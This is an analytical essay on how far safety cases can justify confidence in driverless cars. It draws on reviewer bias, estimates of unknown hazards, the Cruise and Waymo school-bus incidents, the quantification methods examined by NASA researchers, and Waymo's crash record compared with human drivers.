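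A written list of defeaters still depends on its authors' willingness to think of awkward objections. Some researchers have proposed measuring confidence by the share of defeaters that a case survives, but Rushby objects that this score is easy to inflate. A case that survives eight out of ten serious challenges scores 80%, but adding and answering 90 trivial ones raises the score to 98%. He also points out that no one can tell when a list of defeaters is complete.

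With independent review, a safety case doesn't depend on its writers to criticise their own work. Rushby says motivated outsiders are effective critics of other people's arguments, and outsiders have since reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The fallacy study gives some support to using more than one reviewer, since the second reviewer found 14 of the 29 flaws in the first case that the first reviewer had missed. But the Nimrod safety case also had an independent adviser, and a witness to the public inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash complained that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. Reviewers need the time, knowledge and authority to challenge the substance, and Leveson doubted that the American government would pay for that.

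The argument also has to be readable. Graydon warns in *Formal Assurance Arguments* that translating a safety case into formal logic might leave fewer people able to criticise it.

These remedies are all sensible, and most cost little compared with building an aircraft. But no controlled trial seems to have tested whether any of them makes the conclusions of safety cases more accurate.

### How bias shrinks the test

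Confirmation bias can inflate the prior, which makes a test look long enough when it is too short. Suppose that half of all new driverless car designs meet the target from the CBI example, a death rate one hundredth of human drivers'. Reviewers read a safety case for each design and approve every one that meets the target, but they also approve some that don't. The more of these bad designs they approve, the less confidence an approval justifies. With these invented figures, the CBI formula gives the following results.

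| Bad designs that reviewers approve | Confidence an approval justifies | Death-free miles needed for 95% | Confidence justified after 69 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 9 | 90% | 69 million | 95% |
| 1 in 3 | 75% | 171 million | 86% |
| All | 50% | 273 million | 68% |

In the bottom row, every safety case persuades its reviewers whether or not the car is good, so reading one gives them no information. If they wrongly assume that the top row applies, they will stop the test after 69 million miles and report 95% confidence when the evidence justifies only 68%.

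Staged release is also vulnerable to confirmation bias. At the 95% level, if bias raised a company's prior confidence from 82% to 92%, the company could run its fleet five times as far in the next stage before anyone reconsidered.

Enough operation can correct the error that confirmation bias introduces, because a dangerous car will eventually hit someone even if its safety case was persuasive. But there is seldom enough operation before release, and a short test that everyone expects the system to pass would leave almost all of the error in place.

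## Whether unknown hazards can be bounded

Even an unbiased reviewer can check only the hazards that somebody has written down. Most safety cases divide their top-level claim by hazard. The developer argues that the car won't hit pedestrians, won't run red lights, and so on, and concludes that it is safe. The conclusion follows only if the list is complete, so the argument depends on a claim about hazards nobody has thought of.

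### The completeness claim

Bloomfield and Rushby's method requires developers to state this claim explicitly. Any step that splits a claim into parts needs a "side-claim" that justifies the split. For a split by hazard, the side-claim is that the developer has identified all the hazards and considered them singly and in combination. In the campus shuttle example, the side-claim was that the main danger is hitting a pedestrian, and the 600 track trials provided no evidence for or against it.

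As support, they suggest evidence of a "well-accepted method of hazard analysis, performed diligently". Such evidence shows how carefully a team looked for hazards. To judge whether the team found them all, an assessor would also need to know how often equally diligent teams missed a hazard that later hurt someone, and no such figure seems to exist for driverless cars.

Two teams listing hazards separately could give a rough estimate of how many remain unknown, just as the overlap between two reviewers gave an estimate of the fallacies that both had missed. If one team lists 80 hazards, the other lists 60, and 48 appear on both lists, the same calculation gives an estimate of about 100 hazards in all. The two lists cover 92 different hazards, which suggests that the teams have missed about eight, and probably more.

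An estimate that eight hazards are missing doesn't measure how dangerous the car is, because eight hazards that each arise once in a billion miles matter much less than one that arises every week. To work out a failure rate, the developer needs to know how often unlisted hazards occur, and can estimate this without identifying any of them.

### The Good–Turing estimate

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. Suppose that a fleet has logged 2,000 hazardous encounters and engineers have sorted them into kinds. Forty of the kinds appear only once. The chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind is then roughly

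kinds seen exactly once / encounters seen = 40 / 2,000 = 2%

To see why, take one encounter out of the log at random. It would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 1,999 if nothing else in the log was of the same kind. That is true of 40 encounters in 2,000. The next encounter on the road is in almost the same position as the one taken out. (With only 40 such kinds, luck alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 1% to 3%.)

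*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applies this idea to machine-learning systems. Its mathematics assumes that each observation is drawn independently from a world that doesn't change. Counting miles depends on the same assumptions, and they fail here for the same reasons. For example, a log of summer driving in Phoenix can't provide an estimate for Boston in January.

The estimate also depends on how finely engineers sort the log. Pal and colleagues tested this on data from motion sensors that people wore during activities such as walking and climbing stairs. Sorting by activity alone gave 14 categories, and adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement gave 78. The share of activity that fell into thinly covered categories rose as the categories became finer. A developer who wants a low estimate can therefore get one by using broad categories. For example, if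 "pedestrian in the road" is one category, a pedestrian thrown into the road by another car would not count as new.

The estimate also leaves out severity. The 40 rare encounters might all have involved harmless objects such as plastic bags. Pal and colleagues offer a version that weights each situation by its consequences, but nobody can know the right weight for a situation not yet seen.

Suppose the 2,000 encounters came from 10 million miles of driving. The fleet would then meet a hazard every 5,000 miles and a new kind of hazard about every 250,000 miles, or 4,000 times in a billion miles. To keep deaths from new kinds of hazard below one per billion miles, fewer than one in 4,000 of these encounters can be fatal. By the rule of three, showing that would take 12,000 such encounters without a death, which means 3 billion miles of driving, the same distance as in the pedestrian example.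 Good–Turing can estimate how often new kinds of hazard appear from much less driving, but showing that they are rarely fatal takes as much driving as before.

### When there are very many rare surprises

Developers fix the surprises they find, but Koopman has argued since *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that this may not make new ones rarer. His reason is that surprises on the road may have a "heavy tail", meaning that there are a huge number of kinds and each is very rare.

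In two hypothetical worlds, a car meets a surprise every 100,000 miles on average. One world has only ten kinds of surprise, and the other has 100,000. In each, a developer drives 10 million miles and then fixes every kind that came up, completely and permanently.

| | Ten kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | Once in 1 million miles | Once in 10 billion miles |
| Surprises met in 10 million miles | About 100 | About 100 |
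| Kinds fixed | All 10, almost certainly | About 100 |
| Average distance between surprises afterwards | Over 2 billion miles | 100,100 miles |

In the second world, the developer has fixed ten times as many problems and the car is hardly any safer. Even after a billion miles of driving and about 9,500 successful fixes, the car would still meet a surprise about every 110,000 miles. As Koopman, Kane and Black write in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, removing many defects from an almost infinite pool of rare ones makes no material difference.

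The real world is presumably somewhere between these two, and the Good–Turing estimate can help to show where. It estimates the probability that the next surprise will be of a new kind. In the first world, the developer would see each kind about ten times, so the estimate would be close to zero. In the second, almost every surprise would be the only one of its kind, so the estimate would be close to 100%. Companies could calculate this figure from their own logs and publish it, and outsiders would learn more from it than from the number of problems fixed.

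Ordinary objects can also produce surprises. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, compares a person resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. A car should stop at the first and then drive on, but it should wait at the second until the worker turns the sign round. Any training set will contain people, poles and stop signs, but it may not contain the three together.

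### The Cruise crash

A robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from an outside investigation that Cruise commissioned.

1. The pedestrian crossed in front of the robotaxi against the signal. The robotaxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour while she was in its lane, because its software predicted that she would be clear in time.
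2. She stopped in the next lane, where a human driver hit her at 21.7 miles per hour. The robotaxi had been tracking both of them, but its software made no allowance for a collision between them.
3. The impact threw her into the robotaxi's lane. Braking at once would have avoided her, but the robotaxi braked about half a second later and ran her over at 18.6 miles per hour.
4. The robotaxi stopped. Its software had wrongly classed the collision as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull over. A twentieth of a second later it moved off and dragged her 20 feet.

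Investigators found no hardware or software failure, so this was the kind of harm that SOTIF covers.

Cruise's staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". The whole sequence is certainly unlikely, and few analysts would have written it down, but it would have been enough to ask what happens if the car moves while someone is underneath it, however that person got there. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, calls it "quite foreseeable" that a collision will throw a pedestrian into another lane. That is easier to say afterwards, but UL 4600 already had requirements for what a vehicle does after an incident.

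More driving would have revealed the problem eventually. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. RAND's fleet of a hundred cars would have such a collision between about twice a year and once every four or five years. At a rate of one per 100 million miles, the fleet would need to drive 300 million miles to have a 95% chance of at least one, which is more than the 275 million death-free miles in RAND's calculation.

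Cruise produced its estimate in a little over three weeks from old driving data and simulations. Engineers could have done the same work before the crash if anyone had listed the hazard.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. The engineers at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, knew this rule, but in autumn 2025 the company's cars began stopping for school buses and then driving past them while children were getting on or off. In one case, according to a school district letter that NPR (2025) reported, a student was still in the road.

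According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature caused no such trouble until a software release in August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car that had stopped for a bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of the way.

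A list of the dangerous things a car can do is fairly short and might be complete, but the possible causes have no obvious end. A hazard analysis would have listed "passes a stopped school bus", but the cause would have been much harder to list, because it was an interaction between a rule, a courtesy feature and a new prediction method. Such interactions are why Bloomfield and Rushby's side-claim covers hazards in combination. A car with 100 features has 4,950 pairs of them and 161,700 sets of three.

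Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, but that driving couldn't have revealed the fault, which wasn't active until the August release. The new software reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case about a week later, on 22 September, with the fleet driving some two million miles a week. Engineers identified the cause in October and updated every car by 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

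The fix doesn't seem to have been enough. A year later NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the recall had worked, and Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after the update. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026), Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March 2026. Koopman cites the school buses as a case where more training may not fix a known problem, and speculates that the cause is that companies now train one large network to do most of the driving. If more training can fail in this way, the table of two worlds is too optimistic, since it assumes that every fix works.

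### Fallbacks and monitoring

A car can still avoid harm from a hazard that nobody listed if it slows or stops whenever its software can't interpret the scene. The Cruise robotaxi partly worked this way. Its software couldn't reliably classify the pedestrian just before the impact, but its designers had programmed it to brake for any unidentified object that might be a person. The developer can then monitor the fleet, learn from near misses and fix problems before they kill anyone. Combining a fallback with monitoring is the best answer to the completeness objection, because the safety case then needs evidence about those two systems rather than about every possible hazard.

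The developer has to show that the car falls back when it should. Koopman warns that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in situations they weren't trained for. In the invented example, the fleet meets 4,000 new kinds of hazard in a billion miles. Suppose one in ten is fatal if the car fails to fall back, and none is fatal if it does. To keep the expected toll to at most one death, the car can miss no more than ten of the 4,000, or one in 400. By the rule of three, showing this takes 1,200 new kinds of hazard without a miss, or 300 million miles on the road. A test team could stage 1,200 hazards much faster, but only ones that somebody had thought of. It would help if the team kept them secret from the designers.

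The fallback also has to be safe. In the Cruise crash, the fallback was to pull over. The industry calls the goal of a fallback a "minimal risk condition", although Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop, and the risk needn't be minimal. He suggests Cruise may have chosen to pull over because San Francisco had complained about robotaxis blocking traffic. Waiting for a remote worker's approval would have prevented the dragging, but a car that always stays put will sometimes block a fire engine or sit on a railway crossing. Engineers therefore need a list of situations in which stopping is dangerous. That list also has to be complete, though it is much shorter than a list of everything that could go wrong on a road.

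Many fallbacks depend on people. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus's signals were active. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A developer who relies on remote workers needs to know how often they are wrong, how long they take to answer, and whether there are enough of them when a power cut stops hundreds of cars at once.

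Monitoring works best when near misses greatly outnumber injuries, as Koopman and Wagner acknowledge. A car can pass many school buses before a child steps into its path, so Waymo had time to act. There may be no such warning before a car runs someone over and then moves off. Monitoring also can't supply evidence before release. Wagner and Carlan expect every safety performance indicator to be within its threshold at launch, but concede that confidence in this will be low because there is so little data.

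*The case for AVs being 10 to 100 times safer* (2023), an extract from a book by Koopman, suggests leaving a margin by designing a car to be 100 times safer than human drivers, so that it is still ten times safer if the estimate is badly wrong. Structural engineers similarly use twice as much steel as their calculations require, which also helps against loads they didn't foresee. But Koopman notes that software has no equivalent of extra steel, since twice as much code may just contain twice as many defects. A developer can make the car a hundred times better at handling every hazard they have identified without reducing the risk from the others.

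## Whether a probability can be read off an argument

An assessor who uses conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) has to supply a starting figure, such as 90% confidence that a car meets its target. She could read the safety case and pick a number that feels right. Many researchers have tried to improve on this by calculating the number. The assessor states her confidence in each piece of evidence, and a formula uses the structure of the argument to combine those figures into a confidence in the top-level claim.

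### Two simple rules

Suppose a safety case has 20 subclaims, one for each hazard, and the assessor is 99% confident in each. The top-level claim is true only if all 20 subclaims are true. If they are independent, she can multiply her confidence in them, which gives 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If she doesn't know whether they are independent, she can add up her 1% doubts instead, which gives 20% doubt and leaves 80% confidence. Adding never understates her doubt, because the chance that at least one subclaim is false is never more than the sum of the separate chances.

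Both answers may be too low. Suppose that all 20 subclaims depend on the same simulator, which has a 1% chance of being wrong, and that nothing else could make them false. Then they are either all true or all false, and she should be 99% confident in the whole set. The same 20 figures are therefore consistent with any confidence in the whole set from 80% to 99%.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, offered both rules and pointed out their main weakness. The result depends only on the evidence and assumptions at the bottom of the argument, and it falls quickly as the argument grows. In their example, each claim rests on four others, and the assessor is 99% confident in each one at the bottom. Multiplying gives 96% confidence one level up, 85% at the next level and less than 10% two levels above that. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing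 confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, found the same problem in a fragment of an AI safety case, where 95% confidence overall required 99.3% confidence in each of just seven components.

The rules can also lower confidence when a team gathers more evidence. If the team in the 20-hazard example tests the brakes in a second way and adds the result as a 21st subclaim, also at 99%, multiplying reduces overall confidence from 82% to 81%, even though the team now has more reason to trust the brakes. This happens because the formula treats the new result as one more thing that could be wrong.

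### Matching the rule to the argument

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either rule for general use. They require reviewers to first check that the argument is logically sound, and to answer each defeater or accept it as a residual doubt. The assessor calculates her confidence only after these steps, using a formula that depends on how the subclaims support the claim above them.

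Two subclaims can support the same claim in different ways. In one example, engineers want to show that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning leftover code that never runs in normal operation but might be activated by a fault. Tests make them 95% confident, and analysing the code without running it makes them 90% confident. If the two methods miss problems independently, the engineers can multiply their doubts of 5% and 10% to get 0.5%, which makes them 99.5% confident.

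In other arguments, each subclaim covers a separate part of the risk, and the assessor averages her confidence in the subclaims, weighting each by its share of the risk. Suppose one hazard accounts for 60% of the risk, another for 30%, and everything else, including both hazards at once, for 10%. If she is 90%, 95% and 80% confident in the three subclaims, in that order, the weighted average is 90.5%.

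Confidence levels can still be multiplied when each step depends on the one before. To take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week, a developer has to detect the attack, revise the safety case and switch the system off. With 48%, 81% and 56% confidence in these steps, each assuming the earlier ones succeed, the developer is only about 22% confident in the whole sequence.

Whichever formula the assessor uses, she then multiplies the result by her confidence in the side-claim, for example that the list of hazards is complete. If she is 99% sure of that, the 90.5% above becomes 89.6%.

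The table applies four rules to three subclaims Bloomfield and Rushby use as an illustration and to the 20 subclaims above. The averages weight every subclaim equally.

| How the subclaims relate | Rule | Three subclaims (90%, 85%, 80%) | Twenty subclaims (99% each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and their relationship is unknown | Add the doubts | 55% | 80% |
| All must be true, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% | 82% |
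| Each covers a separate part of the risk | Average the confidences | 85% | 99% |
| Each supports the whole claim independently | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% | Almost 100% |

A diagram of the argument would look the same in every row, with one claim at the top and three or 20 subclaims beneath it. The assessor therefore can't get the probability from the structure alone. She has to judge how the subclaims relate, and that judgement can change the probability more than her confidence in any single subclaim.

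Some of the formulas also give odd results. In the example with two hazards, the average is 90.5%, although the assessor is only 80% confident in one of the subclaims. If the top-level claim is that the system can handle every hazard, she can justify at most 80% confidence in it, because it is true only if both subclaims are. The average instead estimates how likely the system is to cope with one dangerous situation picked at random in proportion to risk.

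The side-claim can cause the opposite error. In the unreachable-code example, Bloomfield and Rushby suppose 90% confidence that the two methods are different enough. This cuts the overall figure from 99.5% to 89.5%, below the 95% the engineers had from testing alone. But even if the methods share a weakness, the tests still support 95% confidence.

For subclaims that depend on each other in more complicated ways, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which judgements affect which others and attaches probabilities to the links. In their example, passing a set of tests raises confidence that a program is correct from 98.5% to 99.5%, but a faulty program would also have a 33% chance of passing, partly because the testers might be wrong about the right answers. If the engineers first establish that the specification is easy to test against, that chance falls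 to 13%. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that they "plucked from the air" the probabilities in this example. They think such calculations are useful mainly for finding weak points, comparing arguments and deciding where more work would help.

### NASA's counterexamples

The most thorough criticism of such calculations is *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, in which the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 published techniques. Five used Bayesian networks and one used weighted averages. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or something similar, which gives a claim separate scores for belief, disbelief and uncertainty.

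Where they could, they reproduced the inventors' own examples and then changed the inputs to see whether the answers remained plausible. They found implausible answers for nine of the techniques. They couldn't test the other three because the inventors had published no suitable example.

One counterexample starts with a system that has 21 hazards and good evidence that engineers have dealt with all of them. Graydon and Holloway then suppose that the evidence for one hazard is terrible, with a score of 0.05 for the claim that engineers have eliminated it and 0.90 against. Finally, they keep the same system and evidence but describe 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard.

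| Version of the argument | Score for the claim that engineers have dealt with all the hazards |
|---|---|
| 21 hazards, with good evidence for all | 0.80 |
| 21 hazards, with terrible evidence for one | 0.77 |
| The same system, with 19 good hazards counted as one | 0.08 |

The technique accepts the second version and rejects the third. A developer with one uncontrolled hazard could therefore get a passing score by dividing the other hazards more finely.

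In another technique, the completeness of the hazard list had little effect on the result. When Graydon and Holloway reduced confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. An assessor using this technique could therefore have almost no confidence in the hazard list and still report that the system was probably safe.

Only two of the 12 techniques had any empirical support, one from an experiment with 31 master's students and the other from a survey of 21 safety experts' opinions. Graydon and Holloway concluded that such techniques need further validation before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for putting a critical system into service. They suggested checking whether different people get similar figures from the same argument, whether different good arguments for the same system produce similar figures, and whether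 systems with higher scores have fewer accidents.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the counterexamples apply the formulas to unsound arguments. Under their method, reviewers would never accept a subclaim with a score of 0.05, so they would never reach the calculation. Their method also multiplies by confidence in the hazard list, so if that confidence were 0.1%, overall confidence would be below 0.1%.

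This answer works well for extreme cases but less well for moderate ones. Reviewers might accept a subclaim they were only 70% confident in. If they were 99% confident in the other 19, the equally weighted average would be 97.6%, which is high enough that they could easily miss the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby say that assigning numbers helps reviewers notice a weak subclaim. That is probably true, but reviewers would notice it from the individual figures rather than the average.

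Bloomfield and Rushby also have to address the fact that splitting a hazard can raise the average confidence. If an assessor is 95% confident about one hazard and 50% confident about another, the average is 72.5%. If she splits the better-controlled hazard into ten, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. They call this contrived, because a good argument divides naturally and her confidence in the smaller parts would change. The weights in their own formula answer the problem better. If the original hazard carried half the risk, each of its ten parts carries a twentieth, and the average stays at 72.5%.

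To set those weights, however, the assessor needs to know how often each hazard arises and how much harm it does, which requires exposure data, as in the pedestrian example. Bloomfield and Rushby also do not report the kind of trial that the NASA researchers asked for on their new method.

### How doubt limits the claim

Suppose an assessor can justify 99% confidence that a system's failure probability is no more than one in 100,000. She still has to decide what to do about the 1% chance that it is higher.

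The question came up at Sizewell B, where the software-based protection system was originally supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence for this was strong enough, but a review of the whole plant's safety case showed that one in 1,000 was sufficient. At one stage, some of the reasoning seems to have been that because people were reasonably confident of one in 10,000, they could claim a more cautious one in 1,000 and treat that figure as certain. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) works out when this reasoning is justified.

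Let y be the claimed failure probability and x the assessor's doubt about the claim. If she knows nothing about what happens when the claim is wrong, she has to allow for a system that then fails every time. The chance of failure on the next demand is therefore at most

(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy

With x at 1% and y at one in 100,000, this comes to 1.001%, or about one in 100. If she changed the claim to one in a billion, the answer would still be about one in 100, because her doubt accounts for almost all of it. For the reasoning at Sizewell B to work, she would have needed 99.91% confidence in one in 10,000 to treat one in 1,000 as certain.

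Bishop and colleagues consider this bound too pessimistic to be useful on its own, but a short test improves it greatly. In one example, an assessor is 99% confident that a system fails no more than once in 2,000 demands. Before any testing, the bound is about one failure in 95 demands. After 50 realistic demands without a failure, it falls to about one in 1,750. By the rule of three, those 50 tests alone would show only that the system fails less than about 6% of the time. They help so much here because they would almost certainly have exposed a system that fails every time, or even one time in ten.

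Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a more general formula. They were at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and were writing about catastrophic risks, including fears that a particle accelerator might destroy humanity. Let X be the disaster, and let A mean that the argument about its probability is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Here P(X|A) is the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound. A risk report provides this figure because its writers can't fully allow for the possibility that they have made a mistake. The worst case in the previous formula amounts to setting P(X|not A) to 1.

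Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is also one in a thousand. The sum is

(1/1,000,000,000 × 0.999) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/1,000,000

The reader should therefore put the risk at about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report does. Almost all of this risk comes from the possibility of a flaw, as in Strigini's example of new airliners. More detailed calculations within the same argument won't help unless they make a flaw less likely.

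Ord and colleagues accept the objection that, for ordinary probabilities, a flawed argument could just as easily overestimate the risk as underestimate it. But when the estimate is one in a billion, there is far more room for the true figure to be higher than lower.

The rate at which journals retract scientific papers gives one estimate of how often arguments are flawed. In a large database of biomedical research, the rate was 6.3 in 100,000. A statistical model suggested that it would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Serious flaws are probably at least this common, since journals retract papers only when someone notices a clear and important mistake.

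Ord and colleagues also suggest separately estimating the chances that the underlying theory is adequate, that the model built from it fits the problem, and that the calculations are correct. To estimate how often calculations go wrong, they start with errors in hospital drug doses, which occur in about 1–2% of cases even though lives are at stake. They assume that risk analysts are more careful and suggest a rate of about one mistake in a thousand simple calculations. A long safety case may contain hundreds of such calculations.

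Biomedical papers are only a rough guide to safety cases. Most safety cases are confidential, so outsiders have less chance to find mistakes in them. In the study by Greenwell and colleagues, two reviewers found 29 fallacies in a single safety case, although bad reasoning doesn't necessarily make the conclusion false. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw therefore looks optimistic.

A second argument can reduce the risk if it is independent of the first. If each has a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the risk in the example falls to about two in a billion. But the teams that write the two arguments may share a false assumption, as separate teams of programmers often do. The developer can also reduce the other factor, the chance of disaster if the argument is wrong. Operating the system is a good way to learn about that chance,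 because the evidence it provides doesn't depend on the argument being right.

### How practitioners judge a safety case

Engineers who work with safety cases seldom calculate confidence. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had written, reviewed or otherwise contributed to safety cases or similar arguments for real systems. They had an average of 16 years' experience in this work, and the car industry was the best represented.

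All 19 participants used some form of review, 12 looked for defeaters and nine used checklists. Only two had used a quantitative method on a real system. One participant said that their company's first search for defeaters found about 25 problems that earlier safety cases had missed, around a dozen of which were hard to fix. That is one person's recollection, but it suggests that looking for objections can improve a system even if nobody converts the result into a probability.

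Of the 19, one had a positive view of quantitative methods and thirteen had a negative view. They doubted that the methods work and that anyone could choose sensible inputs. Some thought an argument contains too much detail and nuance to reduce to a number, and some worried about defending a figure such as 86% to a regulator. One objected that quantification meant "consolidating a lot of very uncertain information and producing a number". Another feared that managers would trust a number simply because it was a number, whereas without one they would have to think about the evidence.

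Diemert and colleagues recruited people from their own professional networks, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field. Eleven of the 13 critics knew of quantitative methods but had never used one on a real system. Their doubts still fit what the NASA researchers found, and some of them apply to qualitative methods too. One participant thought the industry relied too heavily on peer review, and others pointed out that nobody knows when to stop looking for defeaters.

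Bloomfield and Rushby give historical examples for and against stating probabilities as numbers. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost, engineers worried about its rubber seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that made the risk look small. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" differently. Numbers would have exposed this disagreement, which contributed to the invasion's failure.

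The critics are right that nobody should add up a safety case and treat the total as a measured probability. But refusing to put any number on doubt is a problem when the developer claims a very low failure rate. A regulator who accepts a claim of one in a billion at face value is in effect setting the chance of a flawed argument to zero. Even a rough guess that this chance is one in a hundred would be more realistic, and she could see from it that the argument can't support the claim without strong evidence about what happens if the argument is wrong.

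## What driverless fleets have shown since release

Waymo deployed driverless cars based on a safety case and has since driven enough miles to measure how often they crash. Its crash record is the best test so far of whether a safety case can be trusted.

### What Waymo knew in 2020

Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix to the public in October 2020. That month, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) reported more than 20 million self-driving miles, all but 74,000 of them with a trained operator behind the wheel. By the rule of three, 74,000 miles without a death excludes only death rates above about 4,000 per 100 million miles.

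The supervised miles are hard to interpret because an operator who takes over may prevent a crash. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, simulated what would have happened without the takeover. They ran the car's software on from that moment and modelled how other road users would have reacted. One night, for example, a car driving in the wrong lane came towards a Waymo. In the simulation, the Waymo braked to a stop and the other car hit it at 29 miles per hour.

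Schwall and colleagues counted 18 real contacts and 29 simulated ones in 6.1 million miles of Waymo driving around Phoenix. Most were trivial, but eight were severe enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle. That is 1.3 per million miles, and Waymo now puts the rate for human drivers in Phoenix at 1.32. The data therefore gave no sign that the cars had fewer airbag crashes than human drivers. Schwall and colleagues conceded that 6.1 million miles was too little to draw meaningful conclusions about more severe crashes.

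According to Webb and colleagues, Waymo's engineers informed the decision to release the cars by analysing hazards, testing the cars in chosen scenarios, and running "simulated deployments", in which the software drove through recorded journeys again. They compared the predicted collision rates with those of human drivers and gave the most weight to severe crashes. Waymo would approve a release if it judged that no unreasonable risk remained, and would then expand the service gradually. Webb and colleagues call the company's limits on collision rates "conservative" but don't state them, so outsiders can't check whether the cars have met them.

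### The record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages. The intervals are calculated from those counts as if the human figure were exact.

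| Crash severity | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, compares Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. Companies have to report far more minor bumps than human drivers do, so the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' self-driving vehicles and kept the 22% that they thought a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers (95% interval 60–75%) and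 81% fewer that caused a non-fatal injury (68–89%). The judgements were subjective, but two of the three researchers had to agree on each one, and they settled the rest by discussion.

### How fair the comparison is

The size of the reduction depends heavily on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and crash-prone, and adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues take the average for the whole urban area and count only reported crashes.

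Waymo's adjustments are reasonable, but the result doesn't depend on them. Across all the areas Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers had 1.49 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's current rate of 0.67 is 55% lower, even though its count includes injuries that nobody reported to the police.

Another criticism is that the average human is a poor standard, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober drivers, but nobody records how many miles sober people drive. An insurance study instead allows a comparison with drivers of the newest cars, who are also a stricter standard than the average driver. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims over 25.3 million miles than drivers in general, and 90% fewer than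 drivers of the newest cars.

Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury figures, because there is nobody inside to be hurt. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger. Teoh and colleagues found that 81% of the reportable crashes involving empty Waymos damaged only property, compared with 55% of those involving occupied ones. Empty cars can't explain most of the reduction in injuries, because a Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes have fallen by just as much. The airbag figures also include no estimate of unreported human crashes, so they are probably the best single measure of the three.

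Waymo leaves freeways out of all these comparisons because it hasn't driven enough miles on them.

### Which claims the mileage supports

By the rule of three, at the human crash and injury rates Waymo uses, a fleet must drive about 2 million miles without an airbag crash, or 14 million without a serious injury, to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers on that measure. Waymo's cars have had some of these crashes, but the fleet has driven far enough beyond those distances to show that it is at least as safe on both measures.

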